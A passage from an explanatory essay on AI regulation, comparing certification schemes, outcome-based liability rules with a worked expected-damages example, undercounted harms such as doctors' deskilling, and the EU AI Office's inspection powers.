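Certificates could spread even without a legal requirement. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data, became almost compulsory because large customers began to demand it. This shows that buyers will ask for a certificate, but a SOC 2 audit examines security controls, so it doesn't show that anyone can certify benefits cheaply. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 to try out independent verification of AI systems, but the verifiers check systems against the state's safety and governance objectives rather than measuring their benefits.

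### What rules on results gain and lose

The main advantage of judging results is that companies can choose how to achieve them. If a regulator set a maximum crash rate for driverless cars, one company could rely on cameras and another on laser sensors, and neither would need permission to adopt better technology.

Outcome-based rules take effect after someone has been hurt, but the prospect of paying damages can also prevent harm. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 million a year and eliminates a 10% annual chance of an accident that would cause $20 million in damage. The safeguard is worth having because it prevents $2 million in expected damage a year. But if victims could prove causation in only a quarter of cases, the company would expect to save $500,000 a year in damages and would lose money by installing it. Better evidence on causation would therefore help prevent harm as well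 as compensate victims. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so for the worst risks governments also need rules that apply before release.

Rules applied after release also give more weight to harms that are easy to count. A car crash is easier to record than a doctor's gradual loss of skill from relying on AI, because the crash happens at a known time and place and leaves visible damage. A company held responsible only for easily counted harms will spend its safety budget on preventing those. Regulators can partly correct this by requiring regular measurements, such as testing a sample of doctors without the AI each year, but only for harms they have already thought of.

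Companies hold most of the data. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as many chatbots are. The AI Office can inspect the company's offices, demand access to the system and order the company to keep its records, with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for refusing. These powers help most once the AI Office knows what to look for. A simpler measure would be to make companies report how much people use a system along with each incident, so that regulators could calculate incident rates.
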